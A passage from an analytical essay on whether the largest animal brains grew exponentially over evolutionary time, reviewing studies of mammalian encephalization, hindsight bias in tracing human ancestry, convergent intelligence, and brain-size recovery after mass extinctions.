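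Smaller bodies account for nearly all of the earlier rise in EQ. Average body mass fell from 1,654 to 207 kilograms, while average brain mass rose only from 749 to 782 grams. Absolute brain size, the measure in Moravec's claim, barely changed.

Reconstructions of ancestral EQs, made with three methods on several published family trees, showed slightly more increases than decreases, but the difference was not significant. Increases and decreases also did not differ in average size. The average EQ of all toothed whales did not change significantly in the last 27 million years. Some whales became much more encephalized, but there is no sign that most of them tended to. Selection may still have favoured larger brains in particular lineages.

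Carnivorans, the order that includes dogs, bears, seals and cats, give a less clear answer. Finarelli and Flynn (2007), in *The Evolution of Encephalization in Caniform Carnivorans*, found parallel increases in encephalization in every major branch of the dog-like carnivorans, except perhaps skunks. A driven trend would produce such increases, but when they compared ancestors with descendants they could not rule out random drift. Finarelli (2008), in *Testing hypotheses of the evolution of encephalization in the Canidae (Carnivora, Mammalia)*, reports that median encephalization in the same large group jumped at the end of the Miocene, about 5 million years ago, while the spread of values widened gradually. A random walk could explain the widening spread but does not easily explain the sudden jump in the median.

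Finarelli and Flynn (2009), in *Brain-size evolution and sociality in Carnivora*, used a larger sample of 289 species, 125 of them fossil, and found both increases and decreases in relative brain size. These changes occurred in particular branches, not across the whole order. A researcher quoted in LiveScience's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains* had expected only a few increases and was surprised by their number and by the decreases.

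### Trends across the mammals

In *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, Shultz and Dunbar (2010) tested whether, among 511 living and fossil species, those that appeared later had larger brains for their body size. They accounted for how the species were related where they had a usable evolutionary tree. Relative brain size rose over time in the sample as a whole, but the rates differed greatly between orders. In primates, its logarithm rose by 0.0136 per million years, which is a doubling every 22 million years if the logarithms are to base 10, or every 51 million if they are natural. In carnivorans it rose a fifth as fast, and insectivores and even-toed hoofed mammals showed no significant trend.

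They also argued that Jerison's earlier data show a widening range of brain sizes more than a general trend towards larger brains. They attributed the differences between groups to social life. Orders in which more living species form stable social groups had steeper trends, with a correlation of 0.92. That figure comes from only six orders, and the social behaviour of living species may be a poor guide to that of their ancestors. Among carnivorans, Finarelli and Flynn found no link with sociality once they included fossils.

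Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, used brain and body masses for 1,504 mammal species to test in a different way whether relative brain size had mostly increased. They estimated how fast it had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the change on the path from the root to each species. Species with more past change would have consistently larger brains if most changes had been increases, but not if increases and decreases had been equally common.

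The pattern appeared in mammals as a whole, but it came entirely from primates, carnivorans and rodents. It was strongest in primates, where brain mass increased along more than 80 per cent of branches and body mass along fewer than 65 per cent. That is good evidence of a driven trend in one order that lasted more than 55 million years.

The studies agree best about primates and worst about whales:

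| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues | Counts of increases and decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | Rise | Rise | – |
| Carnivorans | Slow rise | Rise | Drift remains possible in dog-like carnivorans |
| Rodents | No data | Rise | – |
| Whales | Rise | No trend | No general tendency in toothed whales |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | No trend | No trend | – |
| Horses, rhinoceroses and relatives | Rise | No separate test | – |

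The disagreement about whales may come from the methods. Comparing brain size with date of appearance detects any lasting rise in the average, even one produced by one or two jumps at the origin of successful groups. Counting increases and decreases gives each jump little weight. Whale brains could therefore have grown in two important jumps without any persistent drive towards larger size.

Sperm whales and elephants have the largest brains, but neither belongs to an order in which Venditti and colleagues found a trend. The branch leading to living elephants still has one of the highest rates of brain-size evolution in their tree, about 16 times the background rate for 40 million years. The branch leading to humans has a median rate 23 times the background. These rates multiply $\sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ for relative brain size was about four times its usual value on the elephant branch and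 nearly five times on the human one. A few unusually fast lineages can raise the record even if their wider group has no tendency towards larger brains, and they might also explain why the curve bends upward.

Mammals with the largest brains relative to their bodies evolved them in different ways. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) sorts 1,311 living and 107 extinct species into 30 groups, each with its own relation between brain and body size. Elephants evolved much larger bodies, and their brains grew more than expected for their body size. In early toothed whales, bodies shrank faster than brains. In dolphins and the human lineage, brains grew while bodies shrank.

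By contrast, average brain size in bats and several other groups of small mammals fell more than their body size would predict. Smaers and colleagues conclude that relative brain size often reflects selection on the body, for example for a new way of moving, and is an unreliable guide to cognition. Polar bears weigh about the same as California sea lions and have brains twice as large, but the sea lions have 3.6 times as much tissue in regions linked to higher cognition, relative to regions for basic functions and the senses.

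The count of 30 groups is open to dispute. Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve describes the relation between brain and body size better than a separate straight line for each order. Some apparent shifts between groups may therefore come from fitting straight lines to a curve. This would weaken the case for so many separate relations, but decreases would remain, as would the large differences in evolutionary rate.

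### Evolution with and without selection

Biologists cannot rerun the history of mammals without natural selection, but Yaeger and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in Polyworld, a computer simulation in which simple agents move, eat, fight and mate. A small artificial neural network controls each agent, and the agent's genes determine the network's structure. The starting population was too poorly adapted to survive unless it evolved.

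They measured the complexity of each network's activity as

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i),$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the whole network and each term in the sum is the unpredictability that remains in one neuron when the states of all the others are known. $C$ is zero if the neurons act independently, and it is also low if they all do the same thing. High values require neurons that differ in their activity but still influence one another.

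Each of ten normal runs had a matching run without selection. Whenever an agent was born in the normal run, the program made two randomly chosen agents reproduce in the matching run, and whenever an agent died in the normal run, it killed a random agent in the matching one. The matching run thus had the same number of births and deaths, but an agent's behaviour had no effect on its survival or reproduction. Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

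For the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster in runs with selection than in runs without it. It then levelled off in most runs with selection, because the agents had found a way of living that worked and most further changes would have harmed them. The runs without selection overtook those with it at about step 7,000 and stayed ahead, with an average complexity of about 0.33 against 0.275. Three of the ten runs with selection later jumped to roughly the same level as the runs without it, apparently after a new behaviour spread.

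Selection therefore drove complexity up when the agents needed it and held it down once they had enough. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that evolution within a species is always driven, but not always in the same direction. Gould could still be right that the history of life as a whole is passive, since many opposing drives can together look random.

Polyworld is a weak model of brain growth over geological time. The runs without selection stopped gaining complexity once their genes had become thoroughly random, and the simulated world offered few ways of living. The researchers expected richer environments to favour more complex brains, but did not test this. When they selected directly for complexity, it rose to about 0.9, but the agents mostly spun in circles, so a higher score did not mean more useful behaviour.

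An earlier simulation that seems to support a universal drive measured information rather than brain size. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete for space. They defined complexity as the amount of information a program's code holds about its environment. They argued that this must increase in a large population if the environment stays fixed, because selection removes mutations that destroy useful information and keeps those that add it. Real environments change, however, and a parasite can become better adapted to its host while its nervous system shrinks.

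### What a larger brain costs

Neurons use a lot of energy, which may help explain why so many lineages have small brains. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If the energy used per neuron stayed the same, three more doublings in neuron number would bring the brain's energy use to 160 per cent of what the whole body now uses. At Moravec's average rate, those doublings would take 60 million years. A lineage could sustain this growth only by finding more food, saving energy elsewhere or growing a larger body.

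Comparisons between species support a link between brain size and energy use. In a sample of 572 mammals, Venditti and colleagues found that resting energy use helped to predict brain size after they had accounted for body size. Flight may impose a stricter limit, since relative brain size in bats has generally evolved about 2.5 times more slowly than the mammalian background rate.

Brain size increases less with body size than the two-thirds power in Hanson's estimate implies. Venditti and colleagues found that the relation between brain and body mass flattens, so brain size responds about 44 per cent less to body size in the largest mammals than in the smallest. Neither energy use nor a measure of how efficiently brain regions connect accounted for the flattening. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found a similar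 curve almost throughout a sample of 4,679 species from seven classes of animals. Growth in body size has therefore become a weaker source of brain growth as the largest animals have become heavier.

Large brains also take time to build, which lengthens childhood and delays reproduction, so more animals die before they can breed. Dunbar and Shultz (2007), in *Understanding primate brain evolution*, treat the pace of growth and reproduction as a constraint on primate brains, along with body size and energy use.

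Development can also increase brain size without selection for larger brains. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modelled the threefold growth of the human brain over four million years and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species. In the model, the brain grows because it shares genetic influences with the late development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovary, provided that the environment is difficult and there is something like cumulative culture. Even steady growth within one lineage therefore need not mean that a larger brain was itself the advantage, although reproducing the known sizes does not prove that evolution took this route.

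In the random-walk formula, disadvantages of larger brains that affect every lineage make $\mu$ negative. In the illustration, random change alone raises the logarithm of the record by 0.036 per million years, so a general tendency to shrink by more than about 3.6 per cent per million years would stop the record from growing. Disadvantages that increase with brain size would hold back only the largest brains while small ones still changed size at random, and the record would then follow an S-curve.

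## Whether the trend is an effect of looking back from humans

People who study the history of brains belong to the species with the highest EQ, which may have influenced which trait they plotted and which animals they included. Lineweaver, of the Australian National University, raised this objection to astronomers who hoped to detect radio signals from other civilizations. One of them was Frank Drake, who ran the first such search in 1960. Drake told him that the fossil record showed a steady increase in brain size, which even mass extinctions had not set back, and that life elsewhere should therefore produce intelligent species too. Drake's reading of the fossils is nearly the same as Moravec's.

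### The elephant's trunk

Lineweaver points out that every species has some feature that sets it apart from its relatives and ancestors. If a trait is extreme in a living species, as EQ is in humans, it was almost certainly less extreme in that species' ancestors. A graph of the trait along that line of ancestors will therefore rise towards the present, whatever happened in other animals.

Looking back from elephants also produces a trend. Lineweaver drew a rough graph of a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length, over the past 200 million years. It rises along the line that leads to elephants and stays flat in most other animals, yet nobody concludes that evolution tends towards long noses. Humans have extremely small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that process smell, so a graph drawn back from humans would show a trend towards smaller ones.

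He then re-examined Jerison's graph of relative brain size in groups of vertebrates over the same 200 million years, which seems to show a general rise. The graph's lines represent anywhere from one species to thousands, and humans and dolphins, which have the highest values, each have their own line. Lineweaver redrew the graph without dolphins, birds, and the line for carnivores and hoofed mammals. In his version, relative brain size rises only along the line leading to humans. The lower vertebrates, archaic mammals, insectivores, prosimians, and monkeys and apes stay at about the level they had when they branched off.

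Lineweaver's redrawn graph is weaker evidence than it seems, because he removed exactly the lines that had risen after separating from ours. The others were bound to be flat. He removed three of the eight non-human lines, counting monkeys and apes as one, and one of the three represents all birds, which have more living species than mammals do. He explains the removed lines with a separate argument about shared ancestry, so the case against a trend depends on whether that argument works.

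He also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently, and none has. He gives no examples, but South America provides a test. According to the Natural History Museum's *Study shows how mammals evolved to have bigger brains*, the monkeys there descend from an ancestor that arrived from Africa, and their brain and body sizes then shifted several times. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, writes that they separated from the monkeys and apes of the Old World more than 36 million years ago, when both groups had relative brain sizes like those of tarsiers, which are small solitary primates. Spider monkeys and capuchins have since reached relative brain sizes in the same range as most apes, and capuchins use stone tools. Large brains therefore did evolve independently on an isolated continent, although capuchins still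 do not meet Lineweaver's standard, which is the ability to build a radio telescope.

### Directionless change seen from its end

Suppose that a species with a 1-gram brain splits in two, that its descendants all do the same every 50 million years, and that at each split brain size doubles in one daughter species and halves in the other. Growth and shrinkage are equally common. After four splits, there are 16 species:

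| Brain size | Number of species |
|---|---|
| 16 grams | 1 |
| 4 grams | 4 |
| 1 gram | 6 |
| 1/4 gram | 4 |
| 1/16 gram | 1 |

The most common result is no change. But the ancestors of the species with a 16-gram brain had brains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 grams, which is perfect exponential growth with a doubling time of 50 million years. In the lineage of the smallest-brained species, brain size shows an equally perfect exponential decline.

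The straight line does not depend on such neat numbers. In the earlier random walk, if $x$, the logarithm of a lineage's growth since the start, has reached the value $X$ after $T$ million years, its expected value at an earlier time $t$ is

$$E[x(t)\mid x(T)=X] = X\,\frac{t}{T},$$

with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{t(T-t)/T}$. On a semi-log plot, the expected path is a straight line from start to finish. With the earlier $\sigma$ of 0.16 and a period of 570 million years, a typical path strays from the line by a factor of about seven at the halfway point. That is very little beside growth of almost 300-million-fold. Hindsight alone can therefore produce roughly exponential growth on the path to humans.

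However, it does not produce the path that fossils indicate. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line from 300 neurons 570 million years ago to 86 billion today would give our ancestors about 27 billion neurons 34 million years ago, about as many as a chimpanzee has, with a typical error of a factor of 2.5. The primate *Adapis*, from that time, had perhaps 600 million. *Adapis* was on a side branch, but no known primate of that age had a brain as large as a chimpanzee's.

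Random change at a constant rate cannot easily explain a 45-fold gap, so the human line must have changed unusually fast later. The high rate that Venditti and colleagues found for the human branch fits this. Hindsight may still play a part, because if some branches change much faster than others, choosing the one with the most extreme endpoint will probably select a fast one.

The largest brain alive at each date in the example also weighs 1, 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 grams. Anyone who measured every species at each date would find this rise without knowing which lineage would end up with the largest brain. Hindsight is therefore a much smaller problem for a list of the largest brains than for a list of ancestors. Moravec's neuron list consists mostly of ancestors. Hindsight is less of a problem for his mass estimate, because it ends with brains much heavier than ours.

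### Large brains in other lineages

Other lineages offer a way around the bias. As Mussini points out, any observer must come from a lineage in which the preconditions for intelligence evolved, but those preconditions need not have evolved anywhere else. He reviews evidence that they did, and mostly within the last 40 million years:

| Group | Earlier level | Main growth | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
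| Old World monkeys and apes | About 1 | Within the last 18 million years | 3 to 4 in most apes |
| New World monkeys | About 1 | After the living groups arose 21 to 27 million years ago | 3 to 4 in capuchins and spider monkeys |
| Toothed whales | About 0.5 | About 35 million years ago, then 15 to 20 million years ago | 4 to 5 in dolphins |
| Elephants and relatives | About 0.2 | From 30 million years ago | About ten times the earlier level; 4 in a dwarf species |
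| Parrots | Low | Probably by 30 to 40 million years ago | Similar to apes |
| Crows and relatives | Low | Probably within the last 15 million years | Similar to apes |

The primate values come from a version of EQ that corrects for shared ancestry, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Lineweaver gives both dolphins and humans an EQ of about 8, whereas Mussini gives dolphins 4 to 5. Even so, some members of the dolphin group encephalized faster than hominins, the human branch after its split from chimpanzees, in the last 10 million years.

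Birds and mammals have also converged in behaviour, though their last common ancestor, a lizardlike animal, lived about 320 million years ago. New Caledonian crows make hooked probes from twigs and leaves, and the designs vary from place to place in ways that suggest birds have built on earlier versions. Goffin's cockatoos make a set of different tools and use them in sequence. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

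Birds add to the evidence that intelligence evolved repeatedly, but they also give reason to doubt brain mass as a measure of it. Parrots' EQ also rose partly because their bodies became smaller, so similar increases in EQ don't always reflect similar brain growth.

### The argument from shared history

Lineweaver replies that these lineages were never fully independent. Dolphins and humans separated about 85 million years ago, and their common ancestor already had a head, a small brain and genes for modifying them, inherited from some 500 million years of evolution. He compares these genes to a limited set of switches. Thousands of related species using the same switches would sometimes evolve larger brains in similar ways, even without a general pressure towards intelligence. He makes the same point about eyes, because the animals that evolved them separately had been independent for only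 about 500 million of life's 4,000 million years and had inherited the chemistry of light detection from their shared ancestors.

*A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference, extends the argument to the whole tree of life. Eyes and wings evolved many times among eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, but never in any of the hundreds of other major lineages. The article takes this as evidence that such convergence depends on inherited traits.

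Octopuses are the hardest case for him among animals. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived about 600 million years ago and, Mussini argues, plausibly had no brain. If so, both groups inherited genes for building nerve cells from it, but not the plan of a brain. Yet some octopuses solve puzzles and carry objects to use later as shelters.

Lineweaver uses octopuses for the opposite purpose. They have had 600 million years and have not built a radio telescope, and neither have dolphins, which have had large brains for 20 million years. Mussini answers that octopus intelligence is more recent than the lineage. The nautilus, whose brain probably resembles that of the earliest members of the octopus group, has a simple ring of nervous tissue around its gullet. The vampire squid, a primitive relative of octopuses, has a fairly small, smooth brain, whereas several coastal octopuses have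 folded ones. Octopus intelligence therefore probably developed in the last part of the record, like that of mammals and birds, so octopuses are not evidence of 600 million years of stagnation.

The argument from shared history is strongest against Drake, because life on another planet would not have inherited the same genetic switches. Convergence on Earth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen there. But Moravec's biological claim is only about animals on Earth. If inherited genes made large brains easier to evolve, they would help to explain the trend without making it less real.

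### A predictable maximum without a goal

The strongest replies to Lineweaver hold even if some lineages do not become brainier. Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, sets out a quantitative test of the diffusion hypothesis, his name for a passive trend. Under such a trend, the maximum brain size is predictable even though nobody could say in advance which lineage will reach it. In the 16-species example, one species was certain to reach 16 grams. This also weakens the comparison with elephants' noses, because the question becomes whether something with a very large brain had to evolve, rather than whether humans did.

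However, Mussini reports that Bogonovich's models suggest simple diffusion may be too slow to fully account for the exponential rise in maximum EQ that Russell described. Mussini therefore assumes that the number of species also grew exponentially, which would give more and more chances for high EQs to evolve, as in the earlier random-walk formula. This explanation depends on another disputed curve, since some palaeontologists think the number of species levelled off and that the apparent exponential growth comes from uneven sampling of fossils.

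Rospars also rejects Lineweaver's negative conclusion, but on narrower grounds. He reviews arguments that evolution would not produce intelligence again and finds that none convincingly shows a recurrence to be exceedingly improbable, which leaves the probability unknown.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far animals fall short of humans. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that tool use in crows and other animals makes it uncertain whether human intelligence was an exceptionally difficult step. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is known for arguing that evolution would produce something like humans again, but he later maintained in a talk, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that animals would never reach human mental abilities. Brain sizes can't settle this, because dolphins have a high EQ and elephants have more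 neurons than humans.

### How fast hominin brains grew

Hindsight could mislead us most about hominins, because people have studied that part of the record most closely and it ends with humans, who are the ones looking back. Hominin brains roughly tripled in four million years, which means they doubled every 2.5 million years, six times as fast as Moravec's average for mass.

Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. Gingerich found four phases of stasis and change. Püschel and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated change within species from differences between them over about seven million years. They attributed the overall rise in relative brain size to gradual increases within species, and these increases were faster in more recent species. The remaining differences between species were associated with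 body mass, not with time.

If they are right, hominin brain growth was more than a lucky sequence of species picked out afterwards. Several hominin species were side branches that left no descendants, and growth within them would not appear in a graph of our ancestors. Mussini also notes parallel increases in populations of early humans on different continents, and Neanderthals reached brain sizes like ours. But all these populations were close relatives with similar bodies and ways of life, so they are closer to one example of directional growth than to several. Biologists also single out this small group because it includes us.

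The growth may even have reversed. *When and why did human brains decrease in size?* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2021) dates a decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggests that people in larger societies could rely more on knowledge held by others. *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (Villmoare and Grabowski, 2022) reanalyses the data and finds no such decrease. The dispute matters little for the long record because a 10 per cent fall would undo only 0.15 of a doubling, though it would show that human brain size had stopped increasing.

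### The record without hominins

Removing hominins changes some versions of the trend much more than others:

| Measure | Highest value with hominins | Highest value without them |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | About 8 kilograms (sperm whale) | The same |
| Total neurons | 257 billion (African elephant) | The same |
| EQ | About 7.3 (human) | 4 to 5 (dolphins) |
| Neurons in Moravec's list | 100 billion (human) | About 30 billion (living great apes) |

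Humans have never held the record for brain mass, so leaving them out does not change it. The whale *Aulophyseter*, 16 million years ago, already had a larger brain cavity than the average for any hominin species since. Without humans, the record for EQ falls by less than one doubling. Moravec's own list changes most, showing less than one doubling after the apes of 30 million years ago instead of more than two.

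The corrected neuron series ends with an elephant and contains no hominins. Its growth still speeds up after the dinosaurs, so the acceleration isn't only an effect of looking back from humans.

Claim (a) therefore withstands Lineweaver's objection only if it is about the largest nervous systems among all animals. Their maximum size rose enormously, and would have done so even if hominins had never evolved. The lineage leading to humans is a poor guide to this trend, because its members were chosen by working back from humans and its brains grew exceptionally fast in the last few million years. Even this version of the claim does not make brain growth a special direction of evolution. The maximum length of noses also rose, and people chose to plot brains because they care about minds.

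## What mass extinctions did to the growth of brains

Claim (b) is that extinctions did not end the growth of the largest nervous systems. To be testable, it must specify how fast those systems grew before an extinction, how much they shrank, and how fast they grew afterwards.

### Level shifts and slope shifts

Let $y$ be the size of the largest nervous system on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that one unit is one doubling. If an extinction happens at time $T$, then

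$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,D(t) + d\,(t-T)\,D(t),$$

where $t$ is time in millions of years and $D(t)$ is 0 before the extinction and 1 after it. The old growth rate is $b$, in doublings per million years. The level shift is $c$, so $c=-4$ means that size fell to a sixteenth. The slope shift is $d$, the lasting change in the growth rate. Once the immediate recovery is over, there are three possible outcomes:

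- Size returns to the old line, so $c$ and $d$ are both zero.
- Size grows at the old rate from a lower level, so $c$ is negative and $d$ is zero. The new line stays $|c|/b$ million years behind the old one.
- Size grows at a new rate, so $d$ is not zero.

Growth is strictly exponential across disruptions only if $d$ is close to zero. If $d$ is positive, Moravec is right that growth resumes faster than before, but no single doubling time describes the whole record.

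Even if growth stays faster after an extinction, it can take a long time to make up for the loss. Suppose that size doubles every 15 million years, an extinction removes four doublings, and size then doubles every 12 million years. The faster growth gains $1/12 - 1/15 = 1/60$ of a doubling per million years on the earlier trend, so it needs 240 million years to catch up. That is longer than the 186 million years between the Permian–Triassic extinction, 252 million years ago, and the end-Cretaceous extinction that killed the large dinosaurs.

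After a mass extinction, growth may speed up only until animals have made up the loss. To distinguish such a burst from a slope shift, which is a lasting change in the growth rate, researchers need measurements from several dates on each side of the extinction.

Moravec describes "several abrupt retreats" in his essay on Edge, but his published neuron series does not include any. The series skips the Permian–Triassic extinction by jumping from 370 to 220 million years ago, and its long plateau shows no loss at the end of the Cretaceous.

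### Russell's fifteen points

The palaeontologist Dale Russell found that the rate at which encephalization increased changed near the Permian–Triassic extinction. He presented this finding at a 1979 conference, and NASA published the proceedings as *Life in the Universe* (1981). Russell wanted to know how often human-like intelligence might evolve on other planets, so he collected the highest known levels of encephalization at 15 dates over the past 700 million years.

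He scaled encephalization so that simple invertebrates such as segmented worms scored 1, and assumed that an animal with twice the score was twice as intelligent. The series runs from worms through early jawed fish, a mammal-like reptile, an early mammal and the small dinosaur *Stenonychosaurus* to primates and humans. *Australopithecus* scores 136 and *Homo sapiens* 354.

Russell found that the growth rate changed about 230 million years ago, close to the date geologists then gave for the extinction. At the earlier rate, animals would have reached a human level 60 million years ago. At the later rate, going from primitive animals to humans would have taken 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. He concluded that the origin of life was much more probable than the origin of higher intelligence.

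Growth therefore slowed after the extinction in Russell's analysis, whereas Moravec's account suggests it should have sped up. Drake (1981) left out this change of rate when he presented the result to a wider audience in *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, writing that encephalization had risen at a "remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years.

### A power law, not an exponential

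Russell wrote that he plotted his data on "logarithmic coordinates". His conclusions make sense only if both axes were logarithmic, including the age axis.

Russell's scores rose almost ninefold in the last 35 million years, from 40 to 354. A straight line on a semi-log plot that took 20 billion years to rise from the worms' score to the human score, which is 8.5 doublings higher, would rise by only one doubling every 2.4 billion years, so it could not fit these scores.

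With two logarithmic axes, a straight line represents a power law:

$$S = C\,A^{-p},$$

where $S$ is the score, $A$ is the age before the present, and $C$ and $p$ are constants. The doubling time at age $A$ is then

$$\frac{\ln 2}{p}\,A,$$

which shrinks in proportion to the age. Russell's 20 billion years implies a $p$ of about 0.52 for the later period. The score would have doubled about every 270 million years when the age was 200 million years, and every 2.7 million years when it was 2 million. For the earlier period, a human level 60 million years ago implies a $p$ of about 2.4. Lines with these two slopes meet about 280 million years ago, reasonably near the date that Russell gives.

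Growth on such a curve becomes infinitely fast at the present, whichever date is chosen as the present. Russell met this problem when he tried to forecast human evolution. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so he could not extend the line into the future. He added 900,000 years to every age in his table and redrew the curve, which gave our descendants brains about three times as large as ours.

Plotting ages on a logarithmic axis can also make steady growth appear to slow down. The period from 700 to 350 million years ago takes up the same width as the period from 2 to 1 million years ago. This squeezes early growth together and stretches recent growth out, so perfectly exponential growth would look steep at first and almost flat at the end.

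On an ordinary time axis, Russell's scores grow faster after the Permian–Triassic extinction, so the slope shift is positive, whereas it is negative on the other plot. The scores did not reach 40 until 35 million years ago, so the score 230 million years ago was presumably no higher than that. If it was 40, the doubling time fell from 88 to 73 million years at that date. If it was 14, as his earlier line implies, the doubling time fell from about 120 to 50 million years.

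The data are too sparse to support either result. Only three of the fifteen points are older than 200 million years, and none lies between 400 and 225 million years ago, so the rate could have changed at any time in that gap. Nine points are primates, including humans, so the recent data mostly describe our own lineage.

Russell suggested that the change occurred because ecosystems on land had begun to hold back nutrients that once reached the sea, where the most encephalized animals had lived until then. He did not attribute it to the extinction. His paper lists mass extinctions as one of ten possible influences on encephalization, a list he attributed to his "own fallible intuition". He considered the effects of extinctions before the end-Cretaceous one unclear.

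### Mammal brains after the dinosaurs

Russell proposed that average encephalization among land vertebrates might have stayed level for 10 million years after the end-Cretaceous extinction, until the mammals that replaced the dinosaurs had diversified. His table had no skulls from between 75 and 55 million years ago, so he inferred this pause from the data points on either side.

Researchers have since found skulls from that gap. In 2022, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues examined scans of newly discovered mammals from the Paleocene (66 to 56 million years ago) in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*. Brain size relative to body size fell because bodies grew faster than brains. Then, in the Eocene, several groups independently evolved much larger brains relative to their bodies. *Brawn before brains* attributes this increase to marked growth in the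 brain regions that process the senses.

The result surprised Bertrand, who told Science News in *Mammals' bodies outpaced their brains right after the dinosaurs died* that she first assumed she had made a mistake. In the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences' *Mammals put brawn before brains to survive post-dinosaur world*, she explains that large brains use a lot of energy and would probably have reduced early mammals' chances of survival unless the animals needed them to find food.

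The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* attributes the later growth of brains to competition for resources. Early primates and other modern groups began to develop larger brains about 10 million years after the extinction, when this competition was much stronger. This fits poorly with Moravec's argument from crowding, because mammals had plenty of empty space just after the extinction but evolved larger bodies first.

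Large brains may have been more useful in other crises. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the recent wave of extinctions caused by humans or climate change. The survivors' brains were on average 53 per cent larger for their body size. An extinction can therefore raise average relative brain size before any recovery, although removing the 50 species raises the sample's average by only about 6 per cent.

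### The loss and recovery of the largest brains

Moravec's claim is about absolute brain size, so a fall in relative brain size does not settle it. Existing measurements can test it roughly.

Drake put the upper weight limit for survivors of the end-Cretaceous extinction at about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), which is a fair guide for land animals. *Necdin*, a review of a protein that helps keep nerve cells alive, gives mammals of the dinosaur era an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 0.25. By Jerison's formula, a 23-kilogram mammal with that EQ would have a 24-gram brain. If the largest dinosaur brain cavity held 300 millilitres, and the brain filled between half and all of it, the extinction reduced the largest brain size on land by 2.6 to 3.6 doublings. The loss was larger if the biggest surviving mammals weighed much less than 23 kilograms.

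The fossil brain casts that Jerison and colleagues measured indicate that mammals made up this loss between 46 and 40 million years ago, 20 to 26 million years after the extinction.

Brain growth did not slow much after that. The largest brain doubled about every 6 million years from the 24-gram survivor to the 460-millilitre whale *Dorudon*, and about every 10 million years from *Dorudon* to the living sperm whale. Before the extinction, the doubling time in the corrected neuron series was 30 to 46 million years between the first amphibians and the last dinosaurs.

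If the old line had continued from 300 millilitres, doubling every 30 million years, it would have reached about 640 millilitres 33 million years ago. The horned plant-eater *Arsinoitherium* had a brain cavity of 927 millilitres at that time. By this estimate, mammal brains overtook the old line within about 33 million years and kept growing faster than it. The comparison mixes neuron numbers with brain volumes, which usually grow faster, but that difference is unlikely to explain a threefold change in the rate.

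Moravec's "faster than before" therefore seems correct for the absolute size of the largest brains. It is less certain that the extinction caused the acceleration, because different kinds of animals had the largest brains before and after it. Russell pointed out that a resting human brain uses almost as much energy as the entire body of an active, human-sized reptile. Growth may have sped up because animals with a high metabolism now had the largest brains, not because recovery from disasters is generally fast. But mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for about 150 million years without evolving very large brains, so they probably needed the extinction to start evolving them.

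Bodies grew first and account for much of the increase. According to *Placental crises*, a 2026 review of how the placenta evolved, mammals stayed small until the extinction, after which their maximum size rose exponentially. Smith and colleagues (2010), whom the review cites, also found that the maximum on land later levelled off. Growth from 23 kilograms to the 15,000 to 20,000 kilograms of the heaviest known land mammal is about 9.5 doublings. By the two-thirds rule, brain size would double more than six times with that growth, even without any encephalization.

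The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | First 10 million years after the extinction | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum body mass of land mammals | Rapid growth | Levelled off |
| Relative brain size of placental mammals | Fell | Rose in several groups |
| Absolute size of the largest brains | Far below the dinosaurs' level | Passed that level after 20 to 26 million years and kept growing faster than before |

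### Birds and Asian mammals

Birds survived the same extinction, but the evidence on them is mainly about brain shape. *Multiphase progenetic development shaped the brain of flying archosaurs* compares brain casts from birds and their extinct relatives. Early members of the modern bird group had modestly domed brains. After the extinction, a wide range of brain shapes evolved in Neoaves, the group that includes parrots, songbirds and most other living birds. Flying birds outside that group kept the older shape.

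Parrots and crows, the birds with the largest brains for their body size, probably appeared tens of millions of years after the extinction, going by the dates in Mussini's review. *Whence the birds*, a 2025 review, nevertheless lists the distinctive form of the bird brain among the features that may have helped birds survive the extinction. If so, the extinction favoured a type of brain but did not quickly lead to larger brains.

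In the newest fossil work on the recovery, *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Tseng, Li and Ting (2026) asked whether bodies changed before other traits outside North America as well. They scanned 200 teeth from 37 species in three basins in southern China and divided the Paleocene into early, middle and late parts. They used tooth size as a guide to body size, measured the shape of the crowns, and simulated how well each tooth resisted biting forces.

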